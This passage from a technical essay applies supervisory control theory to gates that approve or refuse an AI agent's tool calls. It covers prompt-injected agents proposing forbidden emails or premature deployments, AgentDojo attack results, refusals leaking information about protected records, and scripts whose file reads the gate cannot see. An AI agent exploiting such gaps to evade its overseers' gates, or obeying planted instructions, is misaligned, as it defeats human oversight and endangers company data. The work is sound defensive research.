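As *b* approaches 1, the expected number of calls under the maximally permissive supervisor grows without limit. Developers usually cap the number of calls in a run, so some runs fail instead. With a cap of *N* calls, the agent fails under the maximally permissive supervisor if it opens the page and then proposes the email on every remaining call, which has probability *ab*^(*N* − 1). Under the stricter supervisor, it fails with probability *a*^*N*. For *N* = 20 and the same *a* and *b*, these probabilities are about 41% and one in a million. An attacker can therefore make about two in five runs fail under the maximally permissive supervisor by getting the agent to keep proposing the email, even if the gate blocks it every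 time.

### When to refuse a safe action

Gu and Zhu turn this comparison into a general rule. Let *J* be the expected cost from a given state to the end of the task under the cheapest safe supervisor. Let *c* be the cost of an allowed call, which is 1 when every call counts and 0 when only refusals count. A refused call always costs 1. Starting from the maximally permissive supervisor, the gate also refuses an action if

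*c* + *J*(state after the action) > 1 + *J*(current state)

The left side is the cost of allowing the action, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and waiting for another proposal. When every call counts, *c* is 1 and the rule reduces to comparing the two values of *J*. In the web page example, *J* is 100 after opening the page and 2 at the start, so the gate refuses to let the agent open it. The gate allows the action if the two sides are equal, which makes it the most permissive of the supervisors with the lowest cost.

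They also apply the rule to their software release agent, which must run tests and a security scan, in either order, before deploying. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent ask to deploy too early, but only when it has finished the tests but not the scan. It then proposes deployment with probability *h* and the scan with probability 1 − *h*, so it takes 1/(1 − *h*) calls on average to get to the scan.

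The gate could instead require the scan first. In this model, 15% of the agent's ordinary proposals are unusable and the rest are split equally among the available steps. The agent then needs an average of 1/0.425 ≈ 2.35 calls to propose the scan and 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 to propose the tests, or 3.53 in total. Requiring the scan first takes fewer calls on average if 1/(1 − *h*) exceeds this total, which happens when *h* is above 43/60, or about 0.72. At *h* = 0.98, the premature requests add about 24 expected refusals per run under the maximally permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the stricter one.

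One monitor place enforces the order. Each scan adds a mark to it, and each test run removes one. If the agent makes premature requests equally often after either check, neither order avoids them, and the rule allows both orders.

### If the probabilities are wrong

The calculation assumes that the agent's proposal probabilities depend only on the current state. After a refusal, the agent draws again from the same distribution, as if it had learned nothing. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that real agents may adapt, repeat themselves or abandon the task. How much this matters is easy to work out for the web page example, again with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99:

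| After a refusal, the agent … | Maximally permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| draws again from the same probabilities | 51 calls | 2 calls |
| never repeats a refused proposal | 2.0 calls | 1.5 calls |
| always repeats the refused proposal | 49.5% of runs never finish | 50% of runs never finish |

The stricter supervisor has a large advantage only in the first row. An agent that learns from one refusal hardly needs the extra strictness, and an agent that never learns gets stuck under either supervisor.

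Even if the assumption holds, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Suppose the developers estimate *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, but the true values are *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01. The agent nearly always tries to open the page first, and the page almost never misleads it. Because of the wrong estimates, the gate refuses to let the agent open the page. This takes 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 calls, while the maximally permissive supervisor would have taken 1 + 0.99/0.99 = 2.

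The mistake wastes 98 calls but does not make the gate unsafe. The rule only removes actions from a set that was already safe, so no estimate can make it allow the forbidden email. The agent will also finish eventually, as long as the true probabilities are fixed and every permitted action has a nonzero probability both in the estimate and in reality. That is a good reason to keep the two calculations separate and to compute safety first, without probabilities.

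Ordinary logs are a poor source for the estimate. An attacker's instruction changes what the agent proposes, so logs from clean runs will make *b* look small. Logs from runs without a gate contain no refusals, so they don't show how the agent responds to one. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a gate and still need different treatment with a gate. No amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish them, but after a first refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

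### Refusals in experiments

Gu and Zhu simulated the release agent with a script that proposed the correct next step most of the time, sometimes skipped ahead, and sometimes followed an injected instruction to deploy. In 10,000 runs at each injection rate, their gate allowed no unapproved deployment and the script completed every task. The gate refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. But the script always continued after a refusal, so the perfect completion rate depends as much on the script as on the gate.

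Ray ran a real language model with 7 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office-type tasks while tool results contain planted instructions. The gates in this experiment were language models that judged each proposed call, not automata, but the agent received refusals in the same way. Each condition had 949 runs:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
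|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.7% | 25.4% | – |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls, and the agent failed nearly a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

Ray also compared 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to refusals that changed what the agent did next. Two runs of a language model can also differ by chance, so repeated runs without a gate would help show how many of the 22 the refusals caused. Either way, counting the bad calls that a gate blocks overstates how many attacks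 it prevents.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal also gives the agent information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows a planted instruction to read an employee's salary record. The gate refuses, so no data comes back. But if the error reads "not permitted" instead of "not found", the agent has learned that the record exists. It can then mention this in an email to an outsider, and there is no obvious reason for the gate to refuse that email.

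One answer of this kind reveals little, but twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. For instance, an agent that tries a list of project names can find out which ones the company is keeping secret.

Software that tracks where data came from will miss the leak, because the refused call returned no data to track. A sequence gate can miss it too. A gate that discards the state a refused call would have led to keeps an accurate record of what the agent did, but not of what the agent learned. To cover this case, the model needs a separate event for the refusal. If *d* stands for a refused attempt to read a protected record, the rule

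*e* → not once *d*

blocks outside emails after such an attempt, in the same way that the earlier rule blocks them after a successful read.

Chinaei's defence also records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a scripted attack of this type, it blocked the final email, which a simpler version without this record let through. This single scenario shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would block harmless calls. Chinaei expects it to block some, and there could be many if the agent retries, because the call after a refusal is often just a corrected version of the refused one.

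Using the same error message for missing and protected records closes the simplest form of this channel, but it also prevents an honest agent from telling a typing mistake from a missing permission. The same conflict arises over how much else to tell the agent. A list of currently permitted actions would prevent many pointless retries, but it would also immediately show an attacker what they would otherwise have to learn by proposing actions one at a time. Gu and Zhu therefore assume that the gate hides this list. Their cost calculation also depends on this assumption, since an agent that could see the list would choose its proposals accordingly. Software such as *MENTOR* instead returns advice after a refusal, which should help an honest agent but may also help an attacker.

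### When to involve a person

Some runs will not recover on their own, and the retry model helps decide when to stop waiting. Gu and Zhu treat handing the task to a person as one way a run can end, at a cost the designer sets. If a few minutes of an employee's time cost as much as 30 inference calls, it is cheaper to hand over the task as soon as the agent in the earlier example has opened the web page, because from then on the agent needs 100 more calls on average.

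If the probabilities were fixed and known, the number of refusals so far would not matter. The agent would need another 100 calls on average after its first refusal and also after its fiftieth. In practice, nobody knows whether a particular run has met a planted instruction, and refusals are evidence about that. Suppose that 1 run in 100 has, that the agent in such a run proposes the forbidden action 99% of the time, and that in an ordinary run it does so 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a planted instruction is then

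- 9% after one refusal,
- 50% after two in a row, and
- 91% after three in a row.

A short streak of refusals for the same forbidden action is therefore a sensible trigger. The calculation assumes that an ordinary agent's mistakes are independent, but a confused agent may well repeat a mistake without any attacker. Such an agent is also unlikely to finish its task, so it needs help too.

A calculation by Ray also supports this. In a two-step model of an agent that retries, the gate relies on an imperfect score for each proposal and may let at most 5% of runs become unsafe. The expected penalty for interfering with the agent was 0.551 for a gate that used the whole history, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one that applied the same threshold at every step.

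The gate should also stop when its record no longer matches the facts. If the deployment system reports that a release has finished but the gate has no record of one starting, that record may be wrong, and so may every decision based on it. In this case, Gu and Zhu's gate stops admitting actions and alerts a person.

Ray treats a human reviewer like any other source of substitute actions, so the guarantee holds only if the action finally taken follows the rule. If the rule forbids every outside email after the agent has read the confidential file, a reviewer who approves one breaks the rule. A company that wants reviewers to make exceptions has to include the approval in the rule, for instance by allowing an outside email after a read only if a person has approved that exact email.

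## Events the gate cannot refuse

In the examples so far, the agent proposes the step that completes the harm, so the gate can wait for that step and refuse it. Waiting fails when something else completes the harm. Suppose a scheduled job copies the contents of a company's shared folder to a customer website every hour. The agent reads the confidential file and saves a summary in the folder. Nothing has left the company yet, but the job will publish the summary the next time it runs, without going through the gate.

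Let *r* stand for reading the file, *w* for saving a summary in the folder and *c* for the scheduled copy. The company wants to prevent the trace *rwc*. Since the gate cannot refuse *c*, it has to refuse *w* after *r*, even though the trace *rw* does no harm. The agent might delete the summary before the copy runs, but the gate cannot make it do so. This refusal is necessary for safety, unlike the one in the earlier web page example, where the stricter gate refused a harmless step only to save retries.

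The gate needs the plant model to make this decision, because the model includes the possibility that a copy follows the save. Schneider's monitors have no plant model, so they would approve the save.

### Which events a gate can refuse

An event is controllable if the gate can refuse it and uncontrollable if it cannot. Gu and Zhu count the agent's own tool calls, messages and writes to memory as controllable. They count tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable. One piece of work therefore often needs at least two events in the model:

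| The gate can refuse | The gate cannot refuse what may follow |
|---|---|
| starting a software rollout | the rollout finishing or failing |
| asking a person for approval | the person approving or rejecting |
| saving a file in a shared folder | a scheduled job copying the folder |
| writing to another agent | that agent's reply |

Which events a gate cannot refuse depends on where the gate sits. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an administrator who assigns a new role to a user. Most parts of a computer system can observe this change but not prevent it, though they can still refuse what the user tries to do with the new role.

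The agent's own calls are controllable only if the agent cannot bypass the gate. An agent with command-line access might contact the deployment service directly. Gu and Zhu's remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox and have a trusted program hold the passwords and keys that the tools require. Without such measures, deployment would be an uncontrollable event in an accurate model.

Listing an uncontrollable event as controllable is the worse sorting mistake, because the gate may then rely on a refusal that has no effect. The opposite mistake may make the gate stricter than necessary. "Uncontrollable" is therefore the safer label when a designer is unsure, although too many such labels can leave no way to do the task.

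### The controllability condition

Let *L* be the set of traces the plant can produce and *K* the set the designer wants to allow. *K̄* is the set of all prefixes of traces in *K*, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. *K̄*Σᵤ then contains every trace that consists of a prefix from *K̄* followed by one uncontrollable event. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* controllable if

*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*

If a run has followed an allowed path so far, every uncontrollable event that can happen next must keep it on some allowed path.

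In the folder example, suppose *K* contains all traces except those in which the job copies a summary that the agent saved after reading the file. The trace *rw* is in *K̄*, and the plant can follow it with the uncontrollable event *c*. But *rwc* is not in *K̄*, so *K* is not controllable. If the designer also excludes every trace in which *w* comes after *r*, the remaining set is controllable. The job can still run at any time, but there is never a confidential summary for it to copy.

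The "∩ *L*" limits the condition to events that can really happen. If the scheduled job skipped every file the agent saved after opening a confidential one, *rwc* would not be in *L* and the original *K* would be controllable. Whether a rule is enforceable can therefore depend on the tool.

Ramadge and Wonham proved that, for a nonempty *K* contained in *L*, some supervisor makes the plant produce exactly the traces in *K* if and only if *K* is controllable and contains every prefix of its traces.

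One half of the proof is short. A supervisor must always permit uncontrollable events, so if one of them leads out of *K*, the supervised plant can produce a trace outside *K*. The plant also produces every prefix of a trace before the full trace, so *K* must contain those prefixes.

For the other half, let the supervisor permit all uncontrollable events after each trace *w* in *K*, along with every controllable event *σ* for which *wσ* is in *K*. The uncontrollable events cannot lead out of *K* because *K* is controllable, and the permitted controllable events cannot because the supervisor permits only those that keep the trace in *K*. The plant therefore produces exactly the traces in *K*.

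Ramadge and Wonham also cover nonblocking supervisors. Let *L*ₘ be the set of traces that the plant counts as completed tasks. For a nonempty *K* contained in *L*ₘ, a nonblocking supervisor can make *K* the exact set of completed tasks if and only if *K* is controllable and

*K̄* ∩ *L*ₘ = *K*

This equation prevents a mismatch between the plant's and the designer's definitions of a complete task. Suppose a coding task is complete under the plant's definition once the agent merges a patch, but the designer wants only runs in which the agent merges the patch and then tells the team. "Merge" is a prefix of "merge, tell" and is already complete under the plant's definition, so refusing later actions cannot change that. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) uses a supervisor that applies the designer's definition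 instead of the plant's. For such a supervisor, controllability alone is enough.

### The largest part that a gate can enforce

If *K* is not controllable, the designer has to give up some of its traces. There is always one best way to do so, because the union of controllable sets is controllable. Suppose *K*₁ and *K*₂ are both controllable. Any prefix of a trace in their union is a prefix of a trace in *K*₁ or *K*₂. If it comes from *K*₁, an uncontrollable event can only extend it to another prefix of a trace in *K*₁, which is also a prefix of a trace in the union. The same holds for *K*₂.

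The union of all the controllable subsets of *K* is itself controllable, so it is the largest controllable subset. A supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive. If two engineers propose different safe gates for the same rule, a third safe gate can allow every run that either of theirs allows. Ramadge and Wonham point out that this result fails in some extensions of the theory, such as those with communication delays. The largest controllable subset can be empty, in which case no gate can enforce the rule.

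For a plant with finitely many states, a program can find the largest controllable part by removing states:

1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this until there are no more.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to the end of the task.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2, because an uncontrollable event may lead to one of the newly removed states.

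The program stops eventually, because it can remove each state only once. The gate then permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a remaining state. If the program has removed the starting state, no gate is both safe and nonblocking. The program finishes before the agent starts, so during a run the gate only looks up its current state in a table.

In Ramadge and Wonham's maze, the supervisor cannot shut the door that lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. Step 1 removes the five combinations in which both animals are in the same room. Step 2 removes the combination with the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, because the cat can walk through the open door into the mouse's room, which is a combination that step 1 removed.

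Suppose instead that the cat is in room 0 and the mouse is in room 3. The mouse's only exit leads to the cat. The cat can go to room 3, where the mouse is, or to room 1, which step 2 ruled out. Step 3 therefore removes this combination as a dead end. In the finished solution, the animals can reach only six of the 25 combinations, and at least one animal is always in its starting room.

Nonblocking is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a robot has three acceptable routes to its goal: *acb*, *adf* and *bcf*. Each letter is a move, and *d* is an uncontrollable push from the environment. After *ac*, a push would send the robot into a danger zone, so the largest controllable part of this set contains only *adf* and *bcf*.

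Once the robot has made the move *a*, the supervisor refuses every move the robot could choose. The robot can only wait for the push *d*, after which *f* takes it to the goal. The supervisor is nonblocking, because there is a way to finish, but if the push never comes, the robot waits forever. An agent waiting for a person to answer an email is in the same position.

### A rollout that nobody can stop

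Gu and Zhu applied this procedure to their software release agent. In the model, the agent receives a verdict on the tests and the security scan before it asks for approval, and it deploys by starting a rollout, which puts the new version into production. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and the agent cannot start a rollout during a freeze. The forbidden outcome is a release that goes live during a freeze. A run counts as finished if the release goes live properly, somebody calls off the rollout, or the patch fails the checks or the review.

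They computed the maximally permissive supervisor for five versions of the release system:

| Version | Reachable states without a gate | Left after removing unsafe states | Left after also removing dead ends | Reachable with the gate | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, freezes never end | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| Rollouts can also be called off | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
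| Freezes can also end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but the gate cannot stop a rollout from finishing | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Two phases, and the gate cannot stop a rollout from finishing | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the version where freezes never end, the gate can supposedly stop a rollout from finishing, and incidents are the only uncontrollable events. Only one state is forbidden, so 26 remain. If a freeze interrupts a rollout, the gate must keep the rollout from finishing, and the run can never end. An approval the agent still holds when a freeze begins is useless, because the agent can no longer start a rollout.

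The program removes both dead ends. But an incident can turn an ordinary approval or rollout into one of them at any time, so the program has to remove those two states as well, leaving 22 states. The gate must now prevent all approvals, and a run can end only with a rejected patch. The gate is formally nonblocking because a rejection counts as finishing. A designer who checked only that the gate was safe and nonblocking would miss that it never allows a release.

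If a rollout can be cancelled, an interrupted rollout no longer gets stuck, but an unused approval still does. The program removes two states instead of four, and the agent still cannot deploy. If freezes can end, the agent can keep its approval and wait until releases resume. The program then removes only the two forbidden states, one with the freeze on and one with it off, because the freeze may end after the forbidden release has gone live.

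This success depends on refusing something that a gate normally cannot refuse. Once a rollout has started, the deployment system finishes it without any further action by the agent. With completion marked as uncontrollable, the program removes states in this order:

- It removes the two forbidden states, which leaves 28.
- It removes the state with a rollout in progress during a freeze, because the rollout may finish. It then removes the state with a rollout in progress and no freeze, because an incident may come first. This leaves 26.
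- The gate must now refuse to start any rollout, so an approval is useless with or without a freeze. The program removes both of those states, which leaves 24.

No safe gate, nonblocking or not, allows a deployment in this version. The gate can permit the agent to call off the rollout but cannot ensure that the agent does so before the rollout finishes.

This version of the gate still has a flaw. It avoids useless approvals by refusing them, but an approval is a human decision, which Gu and Zhu's table still treats as controllable. When they also mark the verdict and the review as uncontrollable, the program removes states all the way back to the start of the task. It removes the state where a patch is under review, because the patch may get approved. The state before the review request then has no way to finish, so the program removes it too. A passing verdict may lead to that state, so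 the program also removes the state before the verdict, and so on. Only six states remain, and the run is already over in all of them. A gate can still be safe by refusing every rollout, but it cannot also guarantee a way to finish.

The two-phase version changes the deployment system instead of the gate. The rollout puts the new version in a staging area, where users cannot reach it, and a separate call publishes it. The gate still cannot stop the rollout from finishing, but it can refuse the publishing call during a freeze, which is the only refusal the supervisor has to add in this model. A staged release waits until the freeze ends, and all 30 states that are not forbidden remain available. This result also holds when the verdict and the review are uncontrollable.

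The gate allowed no unapproved deployment in Gu and Zhu's simulation, but the simulation did not test this refusal. It included no incidents, and the injected instruction only asked the agent to start rollouts too early. The evidence for the two-phase design is the calculation, which covers every state of the model. Simulated runs would not guarantee that coverage, however many there were. But the calculation cannot show that a real deployment system behaves like the model.

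### Giving the tools a point of refusal

The calculation shows that the problem is the one-phase deployment system itself, which has no step that the gate can refuse after the rollout starts. A better classifier or a stricter prompt would not add one. The order in which the calculation removes states also helps locate the fault. After the forbidden states, it first removes those with a rollout in progress, which points to the uncontrollable completion.

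The company could instead weaken its rule to "no rollout may start during a freeze". The one-phase system can meet that rule, but a release could still go live minutes after an incident, which the freeze was meant to prevent.

Many other tools already divide an irreversible action into a preparation and a final step. A shop can authorise a card payment and collect the money later, and a database can prepare a set of changes before it commits them. Whether a gate can rely on this division depends on what happens if nobody takes the final step. A payment authorisation eventually expires, so the gate can safely keep refusing the collection. But an email program with an "undo send" button sends the message when the time runs out. The end of the countdown is an uncontrollable event, so a message waiting to go out is like a rollout in progress.

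The final step also has to be quick. Gu and Zhu require each action to take effect together with the gate's record of it, with no outside event in between. If publishing takes ten minutes, an incident may occur before it finishes. The model would then have to include separate events for the start and end of publishing, and the original problem would return. Switching users from the old version to the new one in a single operation comes much closer to meeting Gu and Zhu's requirement.

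### The same distinction in computer security

Basin and colleagues brought the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable actions into the study of security monitors, where Schneider's conditions had treated every action as preventable. They compare two rules about time, which they model as a series of ticks. The monitor can prevent every action except ticks and failures.

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
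- The system must answer every request within three time units, unless it stops first.

The login rule and the request rule are both safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule, by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce the request rule because the violation is completed by a tick, which the monitor cannot refuse. The same is true of the earlier one-hour deadline for notifying a customer.

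Their general condition is that every forbidden trace must have a prefix that no continuation can make acceptable again and that is either empty or ends in a controllable action. A program must also always be able to decide whether a trace can still be part of an allowed run, and the empty trace must be allowed. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for a monitor to enforce the rule exactly, whereas Schneider had given only necessary conditions.

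The first requirement is much like controllability, because under both, an uncontrollable event must never break the rule. But Basin and colleagues ask only whether a monitor can enforce a given rule exactly. Supervisory control can also be used to find the largest part of a rule that a gate can enforce. For the request rule, that part is of little use, because the gate would have to refuse every request. Once somebody has made a request, time may run out before the system answers, and the gate cannot force it to answer.

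Basin and colleagues also consider a rule that, after a failure, the system must reverse its earlier actions, starting with the latest, before it does anything else. Suppose it makes changes 1 and 2, fails, reverses change 2, and then fails again before reversing change 1. The second failure breaks the rule. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them.

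The largest enforceable part of the rule would again be useless, because two failures in a row would always be possible and the gate would have to refuse every change. It is more sensible to rewrite the rule so that the system may keep reversing its changes after another failure. An agent cleaning up after a failed task needs the same allowance, because its clean-up calls can also fail.

### How much detail the model needs

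*On supervising agents in situation-determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) also applies supervisory control to agents. ConGolog is an agent programming language in which a program can leave the choice between several options open. One program describes everything the agent might do, and another describes the behaviour its owner will accept. The paper defines the maximally permissive supervisor for such programs and gives a method for running an agent under it.

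*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) gives the example of an agent that delivers an express parcel, which must never be delayed, from a warehouse to a café. One road leads to a place where bad weather or road maintenance may delay the parcel. The supervisor refuses that road, even though driving along it breaks no rule. It lets the agent choose between two other roads later in the journey.

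Their main concern is how much detail such a model needs. A coarse model might use a single action, "deliver", for unloading the parcel and getting a signature. Planning with coarse actions involves far fewer possibilities, but it can make it seem that a gate has choices it does not have.

Suppose a coarse model treats "install without a restart" and "install with a restart" as separate actions, so a supervisor can allow one and refuse the other. In the real system, both begin with the same command, and the server decides whether to restart. The gate can therefore prevent a restart only by refusing the command, which blocks both kinds of installation.

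Banihashemi and colleagues therefore require the two levels to match. Whenever a supervisor can restrict the agent to a certain set of coarse actions, it must also be able to restrict the agent to detailed versions of exactly those actions, and vice versa. It must also be able to stop the agent at one level exactly when it can at the other. Under these and some more technical conditions, the maximally permissive supervisor for the coarse model corresponds exactly to the one for the detailed model. A designer can then decide on the coarse actions first and work out the details of each one separately.

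The one-phase release system shows what can happen if the levels do not match. Suppose its designer had used a single event, "deploy", and allowed it only when there was no freeze. The calculation would have classified deployment as safe, because this model has no point during a rollout when an incident could occur. The mistake is easy to make with agents, since a deployment usually appears in their logs as one tool call followed by one result.

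A designer may also wrongly assume that an event is impossible because it never appears in the logs. Liu and colleagues study the case in which nobody has a complete model of the plant. They start from observed traces, a record of which ones completed the task, and a list of traces known to be impossible. The supervisor must work for every plant consistent with this information. An uncontrollable event that never appears in the data still counts as possible unless the list rules it out. A year of logs with no incident during a rollout therefore doesn't justify leaving that case out of the model. A deployment system that blocked new freezes until the current rollout had finished would justify it, but few companies would want one.

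## Events and data the gate cannot see

The gate in the earlier examples received a report of every event, including those it could not refuse. But agents often work through scripts. Suppose a coding agent asks to run a script, the gate approves the call, and the script opens twenty files and contacts two servers. The gate records only one event, "script ran". If one of the files was the confidential one, the two-state automaton is still in "not yet read" and will allow the next outside email.

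An event is observable if something reports it to the gate, and unobservable if nothing does. This is a separate matter from whether the gate can refuse the event, and all four combinations occur:

| | The gate can refuse it | The gate cannot refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | the agent's request to send an email | an error message from a tool |
| **Unobservable** | a script reading a file that the gate could have locked | a colleague copying the file on another computer |

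The script's read is unusual because the gate can prevent it by locking the file before the script starts, but cannot detect whether it happened if the file is left unlocked.

### When two traces look the same

Let *P* be the function that deletes the unobservable events from a trace. If *u* is the script's unreported read and *e* is an outside email, then *P*(*ue*) = *e*. A supervisor with partial observation must base its decision on *P*(*w*) instead of the full trace *w*, so if *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′), it must make the same decision after *s* as after *s*′.

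A specification is observable if one decision always suits both. As before, *K̄* is the set of prefixes of allowed traces and *L* is the set of traces the plant can produce. *K* is observable if, for all *s* and *s*′ in *K̄* with *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′) and every controllable event *σ*,

if *sσ* ∈ *K̄* and *s*′*σ* ∈ *L*, then *s*′*σ* ∈ *K̄*.

If the rule allows an event after one trace, it must also allow that event after every allowed trace that looks the same to the gate, wherever the event is possible.

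In 1988, Feng Lin and Wonham published this theory, and Randy Cieslak and co-authors published it in a separate paper. Its main theorem is that a supervisor can make the plant produce exactly the traces in *K̄* if and only if *K* is controllable and observable. Neither condition implies the other. Tong and Cai (2026) restate the theorem in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*.

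To see why observability is necessary, suppose that *σ* is allowed after *s* but forbidden after *s*′, and that the supervisor cannot tell the two traces apart. Permitting *σ* lets the plant break the rule after *s*′, while refusing it blocks an allowed trace.

Conversely, suppose *K* meets both conditions. After each observation, let the supervisor permit every uncontrollable event, along with every controllable event that continues at least one allowed trace with that observation. Controllability keeps the uncontrollable events within the rule, and observability does the same for the controllable ones, whichever matching trace occurred.

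### A script that may have read the file

Suppose a script runs first and may read the confidential file once (*u*). The agent may then send one outside email (*e*). The plant can produce four traces: the empty trace, *u*, *e* and *ue*. The company wants to forbid only *ue*.

This rule is controllable, because the gate can refuse both events. It is not observable. The empty trace and *u* look the same to the gate, but an email is harmless after the first and a possible leak after the second. The gate has these options:

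| File | Outside email | Traces that can happen | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | allowed | empty, *e* | yes |
| unlocked | refused | empty, *u* | yes |
| unlocked | allowed | empty, *u*, *e*, *ue* | no |
| locked | refused | empty | yes, but needlessly strict |

The first two options are safe, and each allows something the other forbids. Combining them gives the third option, which isn't safe. With full observation, two safe supervisors could always be merged into a more permissive safe one. Here they can't be, so there is no maximally permissive supervisor, and someone has to decide whether the script's access to the file matters more than the agent's email.

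*Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) gives another case in which two valid supervisors have no valid union. It also proves that a largest solution exists if there is any solution and the supervisor cannot refuse events it cannot observe. In the file example, this would mean that the gate could not lock the file. The dilemma would then disappear, because refusing the email would be the only safe choice and so the best one.

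Over a longer run, the gate can keep the file locked while the agent emails customers, then unlock it and refuse outside emails. It can't allow them again unless it gets evidence that no script has read the file.

Some supervisors can force events as well as refuse them, for instance by shutting a machine down before something else happens. Tong and Cai studied supervisors that act only by forcing. These must also make the same decision after traces that look the same, and there is generally no single best one here either.

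### Normality and state estimates

One remedy is to insist on a stronger condition than observability. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, define a set *K* within *L* as normal if

*K̄* = *P*⁻¹(*P*(*K̄*)) ∩ *L*

Here *P*⁻¹ maps an observation to the set of all traces that produce it. If a normal rule allows a trace, it also allows every possible trace that produces the same observation, so the gate's observations are always enough to determine whether the run has followed the rule.

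The union of two normal sets is also normal, because if a trace belongs to either set, all its lookalikes belong to that set and therefore to the union. So every rule has a largest normal part, and a program can compute the largest part that is both normal and controllable.

In the file example, the set containing the empty trace and *u* is normal, but the set containing the empty trace and *e* is not, because the plant can produce *ue*, which looks like *e* to the gate. A gate that enforces the largest normal part therefore leaves the file unlocked and refuses the email. This answer is unique but wrong for a company whose agent mainly writes to customers.

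Normality always has this bias because the trace before an unobservable event looks the same as the trace after it, so a normal rule that allows the first must allow the second. Suppose a script must never delete the customer database, and the gate can withhold permission to delete but gets no report of a deletion. Withholding permission enforces the rule, but the largest normal part of the rule is empty because "nothing happened" and "the script deleted the database" look the same to the gate.

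*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) introduces a condition between observability and normality. Unions also preserve this condition, and it lets a supervisor refuse events that the supervisor cannot observe, so it handles the database rule. The customer emails are still blocked, however, because the check on a candidate rule also covers lookalike traces that the candidate has excluded, and one of those here is the script's read.

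A designer can avoid this problem by running the calculation once with the file locked and once with it unlocked, then comparing the results and choosing between them. Locking the file for the whole run removes *u* from the plant, and the email is allowed. If the file is left unlocked, the result is to block the email.

During a run, the gate can keep a state estimate, which is the set of all states the run might be in given what the gate has observed. The estimate grows when an unobservable event may have happened and shrinks when a report rules something out. The gate refuses an action if it would break the rule from any state in the estimate:

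| What the gate observes | States the run may be in | Outside email |
|---|---|---|
| the run starts | not yet read | allow |
| a script starts with the file unlocked | not yet read, or read | refuse |
| a trusted log shows that the script opened only public files | not yet read | allow |
| a second script starts with the file unlocked | not yet read, or read | refuse |
| its result contains a figure found only in the file | read | refuse |

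The last row shows that the gate can sometimes infer an event from its consequences. Hu and colleagues describe the usual construction, an observer, which computes all reachable estimates in advance. A plant with *n* states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 reachable estimates.

The trusted log helps the agent more than any of the calculations do. If it reports every read immediately, *u* becomes observable and the gate can go back to the original rule, which allows outside emails until the first read.

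### Several gates with partial views

Large companies rarely send everything through one gate. Suppose one gate sees and can refuse document reads, another sees and can refuse emails, and neither receives the other's events. Together they see everything needed to apply the rule "no outside email after reading the file". But to enforce it without sharing events, either the mail gate would have to refuse every outside email or the document gate would have to refuse every read of the file, and both options block actions the rule allows.

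The relevant condition is co-observability, from supervisory control theory. Whenever an event would break the rule, at least one gate that can refuse it must have enough information to justify refusing, meaning that the event is forbidden after every allowed trace that produces the same observations at that gate. The mail gate fails this test because its observations are the same whether or not the run included a read.

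To fix this, the document gate can notify the mail gate of each read. But the agent could read a file and send the email before the notice arrives. The document gate can prevent this by withholding the file's contents until the mail gate acknowledges the notice.

*Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2023) gives an easily checked condition for systems made of several components. If every event shared by two or more components is observable, separate local supervisors can together achieve the same result as the maximally permissive normal supervisor for the whole system. The paper's example is the patient table of an MRI scanner. In practice, the two gates on the agent should treat the read as a shared event that both observe.

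Gates can also obstruct each other. If the testing gate disallows tests until a human has given approval, and the approval gate disallows requests for approval until the tests have run, the agent can do neither. Each gate may be nonblocking on its own, so the designer needs to check them together.

### Effects inside scripts and subprocesses

A gate on tool calls, like the one that logged "script ran", cannot see what the script does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open files, start other programs and make network connections, so a gate there also sees when scripts and their subprocesses do these things.

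The instruction files of 64 popular software projects yielded 1,361 rules that developers had written for their agents. About 16% of the rules, such as "run the full test suite before committing", depended on more than one event, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. Nearly all of these rules also needed context that the text left out, such as which command runs the tests.

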